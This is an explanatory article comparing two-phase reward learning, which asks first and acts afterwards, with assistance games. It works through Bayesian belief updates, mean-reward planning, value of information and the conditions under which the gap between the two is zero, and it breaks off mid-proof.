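# When asking first and acting afterwards is as good as optimal assistance

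## What are two-phase reward learning and assistance, and what would it mean for them to match?

Two-phase reward learning and assistance are two ways to build a machine that acts for a person without knowing at the start what the person wants. In two-phase reward learning, the machine first gathers evidence about what the person wants, usually by asking questions. It then acts on what it has learned, and learns nothing more about what the person wants. In assistance, the machine can ask, watch and act in any order under a single plan, and the plan's score measures how well things turn out by the person's own standards.

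Assistance looks better in principle, since it allows everything two-phase reward learning allows and more. Shah and colleagues compared the two in 2020, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that an assistant could satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning algorithms do. But asking first is simple and planning for assistance is much harder, so it matters when the extra freedom improves the outcome, and by how much.

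### A robot in the kitchen

Suppose a household robot cooks dinner for one person and does not know her tastes. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar situation with a text-based kitchen where an agent makes breakfast for 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences (such as non-dairy milk, cereal in the bowl before the milk, or drinks before food), and nobody tells the agent about them unless it asks.

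The standard mathematical description of such a job is a Markov decision process. Its *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, such as what is in the pan, how hot the pan is, and how many eggs are left. An *action* is anything the robot can do in one step, such as cracking an egg or asking a question. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the current state and the action. For example, cracking an egg might drop shell into the bowl one time in twenty. The *reward* is a number that measures how good each step is for the person, and a *policy* is a rule that picks the robot's actions.

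A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a dinner worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

### What the robot does not know

All of this would be ordinary planning if the robot had the reward function, but it doesn't know the reward parameter, θ, which determines what the person wants. R(s, a; θ) is the reward for action a in state s when the person's tastes are θ. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, called its *belief*.

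θ can be as small as a yes or no, or enormous. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, where θ is the finished house the player has in mind. There are more than 10^400 possible values.

To learn about θ from what the person says and does, the robot needs a *response model*, which is the assumed probability of each human answer or action given θ and the situation. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in each value of θ is proportional to its old belief times the probability of the observed response under that value.

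Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a person likes her food hot or mild, and asks whether she enjoys spicy food. Under the response model, she says yes with probability 0.9 if she likes it hot and 0.2 if she likes it mild (some people say yes to be polite). She says yes. The weight on hot is now 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the weight on mild is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing 0.45 by their sum, 0.55, gives a probability of about 0.82 that she likes it hot. If she had said no, the weights would have been 0.05 and 0.40, and the probability that she likes it hot would have dropped to about 0.11.

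The rule also applies to evidence that doesn't come from asking questions. If the robot happens to see her reach for the chilli jar, it can use the same arithmetic to take that into account.

### The assistance problem and its origins

An *assistance problem* puts these pieces together. It is a decision problem in which the true reward scores the machine, the machine does not know θ, and it may ask, watch and act in any order. The value of a policy π is

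V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀; θ) + γ R(s₁, a₁; θ) + γ² R(s₂, a₂; θ) + … ]

where the expectation runs over the prior on θ, the person's responses and the chances of the kitchen. The policy can depend on the whole history so far, because any of it may carry evidence about θ. Questions can have a price inside the reward. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, for instance, subtract a cost for the person's effort in reading questions and writing answers.

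Once the response model is fixed, the person becomes part of the environment and θ becomes a part of the state that the robot cannot see. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an equivalence that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah's paper.

In a simpler kind of assistance problem, called a *communicative problem*, the person's actions inform the machine but do not change the world. For example, she talks to the machine from the sofa and never touches the stove. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an extreme version, where at each turn the person either reveals the entire reward function or does nothing.

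This framework builds on three lines of work. The oldest is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper also identifies the central difficulty, that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) then presented a hidden-goal model, in which the assistant sees everything except the person's goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The model treats the person as a fixed policy inside the environment that "need not be optimal in any sense".

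*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) then made the person a second player. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human sees θ, which gives the human a reason to teach. This setup also avoids a problem with naive imitation. As Hadfield-Menell described in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, a robot that copies the reward it infers from someone's morning routine ends up washing its own face and trying to drink coffee.

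### Asking first, acting afterwards

A *two-phase policy* has a *query phase*, in which it only gathers answers, followed by an *acting phase*, in which it acts without learning anything more about θ. As a pipeline, it collects answers, fits a reward to them, and then optimises that reward.

The second phase is much easier than a general assistance problem. The robot will get no more evidence about the reward, so it has no reason to act in order to learn. And because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, it can replace the unknown reward with the *mean reward*, the reward function averaged over its current beliefs about θ, and plan as if that were the true reward. This relies on the fact that the stove behaves the same way whatever the person likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the acting phase of a two-phase version of their game.

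A robot that plans on the mean reward can end up choosing a compromise. Suppose it can make a hot, mild or medium stew. The hot stew is worth 1 to someone who likes it hot and 0 to someone who likes it mild, the mild stew has those values swapped, and the medium stew is worth 0.7 to either. If the robot thinks the two preferences are equally likely, the mean rewards are 0.5 for hot, 0.5 for mild and 0.7 for medium, so it cooks medium, even though either person would prefer a different stew. Hot stew has the highest mean reward after a yes to the spicy-food question (0.82), and mild stew does after a no (0.89).

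The familiar real-world case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as part of the dominant way to train general AI assistants. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and an optimiser then trains the assistant to score well on that reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this the standard two-stage framework. The response model is usually logistic, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability is 73% when r₁ is 1 higher than r₂, and 95% when it is 3 higher.

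RLHF is an imperfect example of two-phase reward learning, though. It usually fits one best-guess reward model, whereas a careful two-phase learner would keep a distribution over reward models and average over it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that production teams rarely run the pipeline as a single pass, since they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Such updating moves a team slowly towards assistance, although each round of optimisation still uses a fixed reward.

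A two-phase learner asks all its questions before it acts. It can fix them in advance or choose each one based on earlier answers, and the difference can be large.

Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of diner, whose favourites are beef, chicken, cheese and tofu, and the robot scores 1 for cooking the favourite and 0 otherwise. It may ask two of three questions: "Do you eat meat?", "Is beef your favourite?" and "Is cheese your favourite?" If it asks about meat first, then about beef after a yes or cheese after a no, it always finds the favourite and scores 1. If it must choose both questions beforehand, every pair leaves two of the four diners indistinguishable, so its best average score is 0.75. The robot is two-phase in both cases, because it cooks only after it has finished asking questions.

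Practical methods choose questions as they go. The original RLHF work asked people for the comparisons on which a group of reward predictors disagreed most, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) goes further and looks for questions that bear on the decision. In its illustration, a robot fetches food for a person of unknown tastes and can ask for ratings of four items. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. The method is still a form of two-phase learning, though a strong one, because it updates its beliefs after every answer, then stops asking and optimises the mean reward.

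### What counts as a match

The *gap* is the expected reward of the best assistance policy minus that of the best two-phase policy:

gap = max V(π) over all policies − max V(π) over two-phase policies.

The best two-phase policy can choose its questions, and when to stop asking, based on the answers so far. Otherwise the gap would combine the loss from separating learning from acting with the loss from a badly designed set of questions. The gap can't be negative, since every two-phase policy is also a permitted assistance policy.

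Two-phase learning *matches* assistance on a given problem when the gap is zero. Both methods get the same prior, the same available questions, the same penalties for asking them and a correct response model. Their expected reward, averaged over all the people the robot might be serving, must be equal, but their behaviour can differ. One robot may ask about chilli before it touches anything, while another may chop the onions first and ask while the pan heats. If both serve the same stew at the same time, they earn the same reward.

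The gap also compares the best policy of each kind, not any two particular robots. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran their method in the ADAPT kitchen with every question asked before the robot committed to a physical plan, while rival methods could mix questions and cooking. They regarded this as a handicap. Their robot still satisfied 56% of preferences for users it had no examples of, against 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A good two-phase policy beat a mediocre interleaved one, so the result doesn't establish the size of the gap.

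The *value of perfect information* helps in judging how big a gap could be. It is the expected gain from being told θ before acting, compared with acting on present beliefs. The idea comes from decision analysis; *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the money version to Schlaifer in 1959 and the expected-utility version to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. In the stew example, with only the hot and mild versions on the menu and even odds on the person's taste, a robot that guesses earns 0.5 on average and one that knows her taste earns 1. The value of perfect information is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

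With the medium stew back on the menu, acting on present beliefs earns 0.7, so perfect information is worth only 0.3. The robot is as uncertain as before, but the value of information depends on what the robot would have done without it. The spicy-food question is also worth less. A yes has probability 0.55 and leads to an expected reward of 0.82, and a no has probability 0.45 and leads to 0.89, for an average of 0.85. The question is therefore worth 0.35 with two stews on the menu and 0.15 with three.

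No question can be worth more than perfect information. A free question also can't have negative value, provided it changes only what the robot knows and leaves the same dishes available at the same values. Intuitively, this is because the robot could always ignore the answer, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a proof.

The value of perfect information is also an upper bound on the gap, which is never below zero. No assistance policy can do better than a robot that was told θ at the start, and asking nothing and cooking on present beliefs is itself a two-phase policy, with an empty query phase. For one dinner with three stews, the bound is 0.3. For a hundred such dinners without discounting, it is 30, because a robot told θ once can use it at every dinner.

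The ceiling can be far above the actual gap. If the robot may ask its one spicy-food question without penalty before a single dinner, the best assistance policy is to ask and then cook, which is a two-phase policy. Both approaches earn 0.85, so the gap is zero, even though perfect information would be worth 0.3.

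## Why is reward learning a special case of assistance?

The gap can't be negative as long as every two-phase policy is also a permitted assistance policy. This condition isn't obvious, because people usually describe reward learning as a pipeline rather than a policy. To compare it fairly with assistance, we have to rewrite the pipeline as an assistance problem and check that every score stays the same.

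### From reward learning to assistance

A reward-learning problem consists of a prior over θ, a reward function for each θ, a set of questions, a response model, and a *world without reward*, which has states, actions and transition probabilities. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh put a robot in such a world and let it query a human operator. The operator's answers change only the robot's beliefs about the reward. A solution consists of a rule for choosing each question given the answers so far and a rule for acting given all the answers.

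The robot never sees its reward in this set-up. Cohn and colleagues treat the reward purely as an expression of the operator's preferences. The construction below depends on the reward being hidden, because a robot that could see its reward after each stew would learn about θ by cooking.

Suppose the robot may ask k questions. In the matching assistance problem, the state consists of the world state and a step counter. For the first k steps, the robot can only ask questions, the person replies according to the response model, and the world state doesn't change. Each of these steps earns either zero or a negative reward for asking. After that, the robot can no longer ask questions and the person says nothing more. The robot chooses world actions, the world changes according to its transition probabilities, and each step earns R(s, a; θ). This is a communicative problem because the person's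 actions never change the world.

To see that expected reward survives the translation, write out the probability of one complete history, with questions q, answers c, world states s and world actions a:

p(θ) × [π(q₁) P(c₁ | q₁, θ) × … × π(q_k) P(c_k | q_k, θ)] × p(s₀) × [π(a₀) T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁) T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …]

Here π(·) is the probability of the robot's choice given everything it has seen, P is the response model, and T gives the transition probabilities. The product is the same whether we treat it as coming from a pipeline or from a single policy in the assistance problem. The rewards along the history are also the same, and therefore the expected reward is the same.

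In the spicy-food example, asking once and then cooking the stew that matches the answer earns 0.85 under either description.

If the pipeline starts discounting only when the cooking starts, the assistance version delays each cooking reward by k steps and multiplies it by γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and one question, 0.85 becomes 0.765. Discounting both versions from the first question removes the discrepancy. If the robot may stop asking early, a one-way switch replaces the counter, and the robot flips it when it has enough information.

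### From assistance back to reward learning

A communicative assistance problem can also be translated into a reward learning problem if the first k steps allow only questions, the later steps allow only world actions, and the person's behaviour in those later steps reveals nothing about θ. Her behaviour in the first k steps becomes the response model, the transitions in the later steps define the world without reward, and the prior stays the same.

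Conversely, we can split any policy for this problem at step k into a rule for choosing questions and a rule for acting given the answers. Together, these rules solve the reward-learning problem, and recombining them recovers the original policy. The history probabilities are the same product as before, so the score doesn't change in this direction either. Reward learning is therefore equivalent to assistance problems of this shape.

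In a communicative problem, the person may reveal what she wants only after the assistant has started acting. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* compares this to an Uber driver without a customer, who can drive to a spot close to many likely customers. The eventual passenger does nothing but communicate a destination, but the driver has already done something useful before hearing it.

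### Two separate restrictions

So reward learning is assistance with two restrictions. The robot cannot take world actions until the questions end, and it cannot learn anything more about θ afterwards.

The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained breaks both. It digs out a foundation while it still knows little about the house, because digging requires little knowledge of the goal. It also keeps learning as it builds. In one episode, the assistant made the walls too tall, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the rest.

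A problem can also have one restriction without the other. A robot might chop onions while it asks questions, then cook without observing the person, so it acts early but learns nothing later. Another robot might wait for the last answer before it touches anything, but keep learning by watching the person's face as she tastes the sauce. The two restrictions can therefore reduce the robot's performance by different amounts in the same kitchen.

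Now remove both restrictions. The robot can still run its two-phase policy by asking its questions first and ignoring whatever it notices later. If the pan goes on heating during the conversation, the two-phase policy pays for the delay, but it remains available. Let Π be the set of all assistance policies in this kitchen and Π₂ the set of two-phase policies. Π contains Π₂, so

max V(π) over Π ≥ max V(π) over Π₂.

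The best policy in a larger set is at least as good as the best policy in a smaller set inside it, so the gap (the left side minus the right side) is never negative. This holds for any prior, response model and discount factor. The result is weak because it doesn't show how big the gap is or when it is zero.

### Why the acting phase should use the mean reward

When the questions are over, the robot has a belief b(θ) that will not change again. It does best to plan as if the mean reward,

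R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ),

were the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a robot that has watched an expert, and their argument works for any source of beliefs.

Fix some policy π for the acting phase. Let w(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, where a visit at step 0 counts as 1, a visit at step 1 counts as γ, and so on. The value of π to a person with tastes θ is then

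V(π; θ) = Σ w(s, a) R(s, a; θ),

summed over all states and actions. The weights w do not depend on θ, because θ affects neither the transitions nor anything the robot sees in this phase. Averaging over the belief therefore gives

Σ_θ b(θ) V(π; θ) = Σ w(s, a) R̄(s, a).

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is R̄. Since the two sides are equal for every policy, any policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

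For example, take a plan to serve the hot stew tonight and the medium stew tomorrow, with γ = 0.9 and a 0.82 probability that the person likes her food hot. The plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.63 if she likes it hot and 0 + 0.63 = 0.63 if she likes it mild, so its expected value is 0.82 × 1.63 + 0.18 × 0.63 = 1.45. With mean rewards, tonight's stew is worth 0.82 and tomorrow's is worth 0.63 after discounting, which also adds up to 1.45.

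The argument relies on the claim that w doesn't depend on θ, which is false for a robot that is still learning. Before the robot asks its spicy-food question, it has a 0.55 probability of ending up cooking the hot stew and a 0.45 probability of cooking the mild stew, and each has a mean reward of 0.5 under its present belief. Multiplying these probabilities by the mean rewards and adding the results gives 0.5, but the robot will earn 0.85. The extra 0.35 comes from the correlation between what it cooks and what she likes, which requires the robot to learn something before dinner.

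The claim would also fail if the person acted on the world herself during the acting phase. If she salts the pan to her own taste, what happens in the pan depends on θ, even if the robot ignores her.

Averaging over the belief can lead to a different choice than planning for the most likely θ. If the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the person likes her food hot, planning for the most likely case means cooking the hot stew, for an expected reward of 0.6, while the medium stew would earn 0.7. Ramachandran and Amir show that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a particular prior. They compared that algorithm with averaging on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, and averaging produced policies that lost substantially less reward. But the two methods also used different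 priors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot that makes office supplies. The person's θ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, so she cares only about staples if θ = 0 and only about paperclips if θ = 1. The robot starts with a uniform belief over θ.

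In the example, the person first makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot watches, and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

If she makes two staples, the robot's belief becomes uniform from 0 to 1/3. The mean of that range is 1/6, and because the reward is linear in θ, the mean reward is simply the reward at θ = 1/6. The robot should act as if θ were exactly 1/6, even though it has no particular reason to think so. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15. The other cases work the same way:

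| She makes | Belief about θ | Mean θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | uniform, 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 |
| 1 of each | uniform, 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| 2 paperclips | uniform, 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** |

Each row has probability 1/3, so the robot earns an average of (75 + 50 + 75)/3 ≈ 66.7, not counting the person's own two items. Without the demonstration, it would make 50 of each and earn 50.

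If the robot knew θ, it would make only staples whenever θ was below 4/9 and only paperclips whenever θ was above 5/9, and would average about 67.8. So one demonstration captures most of the value of perfect information. The shortfall comes entirely from the middle row. For example, a person with θ = 0.4 makes one of each, so the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, while 90 staples would have been worth 54.

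### Why this is no harder than ordinary planning

The theorem lets the unknown reward in the acting phase be replaced with the mean reward, R̄. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, so any standard planning method can solve the resulting problem. Cohn and colleagues conclude that planning with uncertainty only about rewards is "no harder" than solving a traditional Markov decision process, as long as the mean reward is easy to calculate.

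The mean reward is easy to calculate from a short list of candidate reward functions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 candidates, the calculation takes 500,000 multiplications. It can also be manageable for an enormous range of θ if the reward breaks into small pieces. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so the mean reward for placing a block is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that it is correct. The robot needs probabilities for each position in the grid, but it doesn't have to list all 10^400 houses. Estimating those probabilities is the hard part, and Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network to predict the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir couldn't calculate their mean reward exactly either, so they drew a sample of reward functions from the robot's belief and averaged them.

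Since only the mean reward matters in the acting phase, beliefs with similar mean rewards have similar values. Cohn and colleagues use this to save computation when a robot chooses a question and has to evaluate every belief an answer might produce. They group beliefs with similar mean rewards and plan once for each group. In their experiment, planning for 20 groups did nearly as well as planning for all 382 possible beliefs, in about 30% of the computing time.

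If the mean rewards under two beliefs never differ by more than ε, the best acting policies differ in value by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Cohn and colleagues' theorem as printed gives this bound for the average reward of a robot that knows θ, but the bound is false for that quantity. A belief split evenly between a person who likes hot stew and one who likes mild stew can have the same mean rewards (ε = 0) as certainty about a person who values both stews at 0.5 and medium stew at 0.7. A robot that knew θ would earn 1 under the first belief and 0.7 under the second.

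None of this carries over to uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose a burner either always lights or never does, with even odds, and the robot has two tries. It gets a flame with probability 0.5. An "average burner" that lit half the time on each try would give 0.75. Averaging fails here because the result of the first try reveals the result of the second. For generality, Fern and colleagues let the transitions in their model depend on the person's goal, and the mean-reward theorem does not hold in such a model.

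### The full assistance problem

Without the two restrictions, the robot has to consider both what it might cook and what it might learn when it plans. If the model of how the person responds is fixed, the person can be treated as part of the environment, and the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Its state is the pair (s, θ), of which the robot sees only s. When the robot takes action a, the person takes some action h with probability P(h | s, θ), where s includes the robot's latest question. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, h, a), while θ stays the same. The robot sees h and s′, and updates its belief by

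b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(h | s, θ).

Fern and colleagues describe their version of this problem as a collection of ordinary decision processes, one for each goal. The assistant starts in one of them but can't see which. With 1,000 kitchen states and four kinds of diner, there are four copies of the kitchen, which makes 4,000 hidden states. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a household helper, calls the same structure "mixed-observability" because the helper can see the world but not the goal.

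Planning questions this way predates assistance. Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, used it to choose what to ask a user, weighing the effort of asking against the quality of the final decision. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a version in which the person's actions only provide information from one in which they also change the world. Both have a fixed model of the person.

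The model has to be fixed because what the robot can infer from an action depends on what the person would have done with other tastes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states in general terms that the robot's belief update depends on the person's whole policy, not only on the action it observes. In the office-supplies example, the robot's mean for θ was 1/6 after the person made two staples. If she instead made two staples whenever θ was below 1/2, the mean would be 1/4. A robot that doesn't know which policy she follows has to treat the policy as another unknown before it can apply Bayes' rule.

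Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not fix the person's behaviour, and still need only one hidden state for each pair of s and θ. They imagine a coordinator who plans for both players and gives the person a rule for what to do under each θ. With four kinds of diner and three possible human actions, the coordinator has 3⁴ = 81 such rules to choose from at every step. This approach also assumes that a designer can program the person as well as the robot, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

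With the response model fixed, the robot needs to remember only the world state and its current belief about θ. Its expected reward at each step is still the mean reward under that belief. But an action can now be worth taking because of the belief it leads to, so the robot can no longer plan using only the mean reward under its current belief, and the problem becomes much harder to solve in general. With a two-phase policy, this difficulty arises only while the robot is asking questions.

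## When does asking first lose nothing?

A robot that would ask the spicy-food question while the pan heats loses nothing by asking it before touching anything, because it can store the answer and look it up when the pan is hot.

Asking first loses nothing even when the assistance policy is long and complicated, provided the robot can learn early what that policy would have learned later.

### A theorem and its proof

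Take an assistance problem that opens with a period for questions, before the robot does anything in the world. The gap is zero if all of these hold:

- Early questions are free. They cost no reward, take no time, and don't use up a limited supply of questions.
- Early answers can replace later evidence. For at least one optimal assistance policy, π*, the robot can use the early answers to generate a substitute for every later response that π* relies on. Each substitute has the same probability as the real response, given θ and everything π* has seen so far.
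- The problem is communicative, so the person's actions never change the world.
- θ stays the same throughout, and the response model is correct.

To prove this, we build a two-phase copy of π*. The copy asks its questions first and stores the answers. It then chooses actions by the same rule as π*, but wherever π* would look at what the person has just said or done, the copy generates a substitute from its stored answers. Wherever π* would ask a late question, the copy waits for one step. (This assumes that waiting for a step does the same to the kitchen as asking for a step.)

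Given θ, the probability of a complete history under π* is

p(s₀) × [P(h₀ | s₀, θ) π*(a₀) T(s₁ | s₀, a₀)] × [P(h₁ | s₁, θ) π*(a₁) T(s₂ | s₁, a₁)] × …

The notation is the same as before, with h for the person's response.

Switching to the copy changes none of these factors. The substitutes have the same probabilities as the real responses, and the copy chooses actions by the same rule. The transitions don't depend on h, so it doesn't matter if the person's real behaviour differs from the substitute. The copy therefore earns at least as much as π*, and it avoids any penalties π* incurs for late questions.

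The copy is a two-phase policy, because it uses nothing that the person says or does after the early answers. So the best two-phase policy earns at least V(π*). No assistance policy can earn more than that, so the gap is zero.

The robot doesn't have to run this copy or know what π* is. If it gets the same answers and plans on the mean reward, it does at least as well as the copy.

The communicative condition matters because the substitutes are imaginary. If the person sometimes salts the sauce herself, the copy might generate a substitute in which she has salted it when she hasn't, and then cook as if the sauce were already salted. The condition that θ stays the same prevents the robot from cooking on Thursday for tastes she described on Monday but no longer has.

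### Turning good evidence into worse evidence

An early answer can replace something the robot would have seen later, because the robot can use the answer to simulate what it would have seen. Suppose the person reaches for the chilli jar with probability 0.9 if she likes her food hot and 0.2 if she likes it mild. A robot that has already asked "hot or mild?" and got a truthful answer can draw a random number to simulate whether she reaches for the jar, using 0.9 if she said hot and 0.2 if she said mild. If it cooked according to the simulated result, it would earn 0.85, the same as if it had watched her. It would do better to cook according to the answer itself, which earns 1.

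Statisticians call this *garbling*. David Blackwell used it to compare sources of evidence, as *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes. By his criterion, one source is more informative than another if it supports decisions at least as good in every task and under every prior. He showed that this holds exactly when the first source can be garbled into the second.

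Bennouna and colleagues point out that this requirement is strict, since in practice people usually care about one task. The theorem above requires less, because the early answers only have to replace the evidence that one optimal policy uses. This weaker requirement is also necessary when the other conditions hold, because if the gap is zero, the best two-phase policy is itself an optimal assistance policy, and it uses only early answers.

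### Irreversible and informative actions

If the early questions are complete and immediate and carry no penalty, the robot has all its answers before it takes any irreversible action or any action in the world that partly reveals θ. Such actions then do no harm, so asking first doesn't need separate requirements to rule them out.

Once chilli is in the pot, for example, nobody can take it out. But if the robot can ask "hot or mild?" and get a truthful answer at once, it already knows what to do when it picks up the chilli, so it loses nothing by being unable to remove the chilli later.

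A theorem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* shows how timing matters. In its model, the person reveals the whole reward function at a random time. The robot's score combines the mean reward it collects while it waits with its ability, from the state it is in when the wait ends, to serve whichever reward function turns out to be true. If the person reveals everything at time zero, the robot's plan for the waiting period doesn't matter because the robot never uses it. If she never reveals anything, the robot can do no better than maximise the mean reward, which a two-phase robot with no questions would also do.

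Asking first therefore loses nothing at either extreme. In between, keeping options open can be valuable, and the loss from asking first depends on the delay. Cohn and colleagues show that a robot in this position has to plan its question together with what it does while waiting, because the value of an answer depends on the state the robot is in when the answer arrives.

Actions that reveal the person's preferences are similar. If she can say beforehand exactly how salty she likes her sauce, the robot gains nothing from watching her face as she tastes it. But if she only finds out by tasting, no early question can replace the tasting, and the two-phase robot may do worse than optimal assistance.

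The conditions also interact. Suppose the menu has the same three stews as before and the person will truthfully answer "hot or mild?", but asking may carry a penalty of 0.1. In some kitchens, the robot will also learn her taste with certainty by seeing which spice jar she takes from the shelf while it chops onions.

| Price of the question | Does the robot see the jar? | Best two-phase reward | Best assistance reward | Gap |
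|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

A penalty for asking doesn't create a gap between the two robots on its own, because both incur it. Seeing the jar doesn't create one either if asking carries no penalty. But when asking carries a penalty and the jar can be seen, the assistance robot skips the question and waits to see the jar, while the two-phase robot has to incur the penalty to get the same information.

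An informative action matters when it takes less time or effort than asking, or reveals something the answers don't. An irreversible action matters when the robot has to take it before getting an answer, perhaps because the person is slow to reply. Asking can also change the state of the world. For example, the onions may burn if the robot has to leave the stove to ask.

### Questions that settle the decision

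Asking first loses nothing if the early answers always identify a policy that is best for the person. A two-phase robot then gets as much reward as a robot that was told θ at the start, and no assistance policy can get more. The two-phase robot may still be very uncertain about θ, because many values of θ may share the same best policy.

In the simplest case, one policy is best for every θ the robot considers possible. The value of perfect information is then zero, so the gap, which lies between zero and that value, is also zero. This holds no matter how much asking reduces the reward or delays the robot.

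Bennouna and colleagues work out exactly which questions settle a decision in a *linear program*, where the task is to choose a point x from a region with flat sides to minimise a cost c·x. The vector c lists the cost of each component of x. In their version, the region is known but c is not. In their example, a city wants the cheapest route for a subway line and can commission engineering studies of possible segments. If both ends of the line are in the north, the cost of digging in the far south probably doesn't matter.

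Planning in the acting phase is also a linear program (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017, *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*). The robot chooses the expected visit counts w(s, a) used in the mean-reward proof, subject to constraints set by the transition probabilities. The unknown reward function plays the same role as the unknown subway costs.

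A set of questions is *sufficient*, by Bennouna and colleagues' definition, if any two cost vectors that would produce the same answers also have the same optimal solutions. Their main theorem concerns the differences between solutions that could turn out to be optimal. The questions are sufficient if and only if the robot can work out the cost of every such difference by scaling and adding its answers, together with what it already knew. (The theorem assumes exact answers and a set of possible cost vectors that is convex and has no boundary points. They also extend it to noisy answers.)

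For example, suppose the robot will cook one of ten dishes and already knows that the person's favourite is the curry, the stew or the pie. To pick the best dish, it only needs to learn how much more she would enjoy the curry than the stew, and how much more than the pie. It doesn't need to know how much she likes the curry in absolute terms, or anything more about the other seven dishes. Similarly, the food-fetching robot of Lindner and colleagues didn't need to learn the cherry's value, because it cancelled out of the difference between the two routes.

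This theorem requires the robot to commit in advance to one set of questions that works for every possible person. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (Ye, Amin and Özdağlar, 2026) studies a weaker requirement, *pointwise sufficiency*, under which the answers only have to settle the decision for the actual person. If she turns out to love curry, the robot doesn't have to know whether she prefers stew to pie.

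Ye and colleagues also show that recognising a sufficient set of questions is hard. Even deciding whether the robot needs to ask any questions is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such problem unless P = NP.

The weaker requirement is easier to meet. Under a standard technical assumption about the region, their algorithm finds pointwise-sufficient questions in polynomial time. It never uses more questions than the smallest set that works for everyone. It can also collect useful questions from past cases. If that smallest set has d questions and the algorithm has seen n cases, the probability that its questions fail to settle the next case is at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

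### Asking which policy is best

A robot that can ask just one question, with a limited number of possible answers, loses nothing by restricting itself to questions of the form "Which of these policies do you prefer?" Zhang and colleagues prove this, assuming that the person is certain of her preferences and always picks the option that is best for her. They adapt the result from a more general theorem about decisions in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014).

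The proof starts with any question that has k possible answers. Let π₁ be the policy the robot would follow after the first answer, π₂ the policy it would follow after the second, and so on. Now replace the question with a direct choice between these k policies. If P(j | θ) is the probability of answer j to the original question, then

Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_j P(j | θ) V(π_j; θ) ≤ Σ_θ p(θ) max_j V(π_j; θ).

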